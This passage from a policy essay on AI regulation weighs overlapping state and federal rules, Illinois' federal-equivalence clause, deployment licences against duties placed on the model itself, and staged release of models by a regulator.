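Overlap between governments may be the more serious drawback. A developer could soon be regulated by California, New York, Illinois, a federal regulator and the EU. The three states do share their thresholds and most definitions, though, and Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programmes to need only modest changes for Illinois. Illinois also lets a developer comply with a federal standard instead, once the state has found it substantially equivalent. That clause is a better way to reduce duplication than overriding state laws before a federal replacement exists. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators in September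 for a strong federal minimum that states could exceed. Their approach keeps the protection but gives up some of the uniformity that companies want.

Small companies would mostly fall below the threshold for the developer's duties, but one that deploys AI in a high-stakes context would still need a licence. Class licences and the developer's file would both help it. In the game, too, the specialist did much better when both parties faced a floor than when it alone faced the same floor.

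### The return of the model rule

Supporters of use-based regulation can fairly object to this combination. They wanted deployment licences so that nobody would have to judge a general-purpose model as a whole, but the combined law requires three such judgements before the first customer applies for a licence. It also shares problems with SB 1047, including a threshold that goes out of date and rules that bind a model regardless of how it is used.

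The combined law resolves part of the complaint. A developer could not meet the original bounds requirement for a general-purpose model because it would have had to prove what the model cannot do. Most of the duties in the combined law don't require that proof. A company can show that its weights are protected at a given level of security, or that a training run has no route to the internet, without knowing everything the model is capable of. Not knowing a model's capabilities also strengthens the case for containing it. These duties place no burden on a poetry app, since they fall on the developer regardless of what the app does.

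Combining duties on the model with licences for deployments does not settle whether a model should be released. To decide whether to block a model, or to approve it under a law like the MONITOR Act, officials must judge the whole model, and their tests are poor at showing that an ability is absent. They will sometimes hold back a harmless model, leaving hospitals to wait for a better assistant. They will also approve models with abilities nobody found.

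A regulator could reduce the harm from those errors by releasing models in steps, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, instead of approving or refusing them outright. Vetted organisations would get a model first, and wider access would follow unless the regulator found a specific reason to object. The decision to widen access would still be about the model. Deployment licences could inform that decision, because a few hundred monitored deployments would show how the model behaves in real use. They could not replace it, because none of those operators would be trying to build a weapon.
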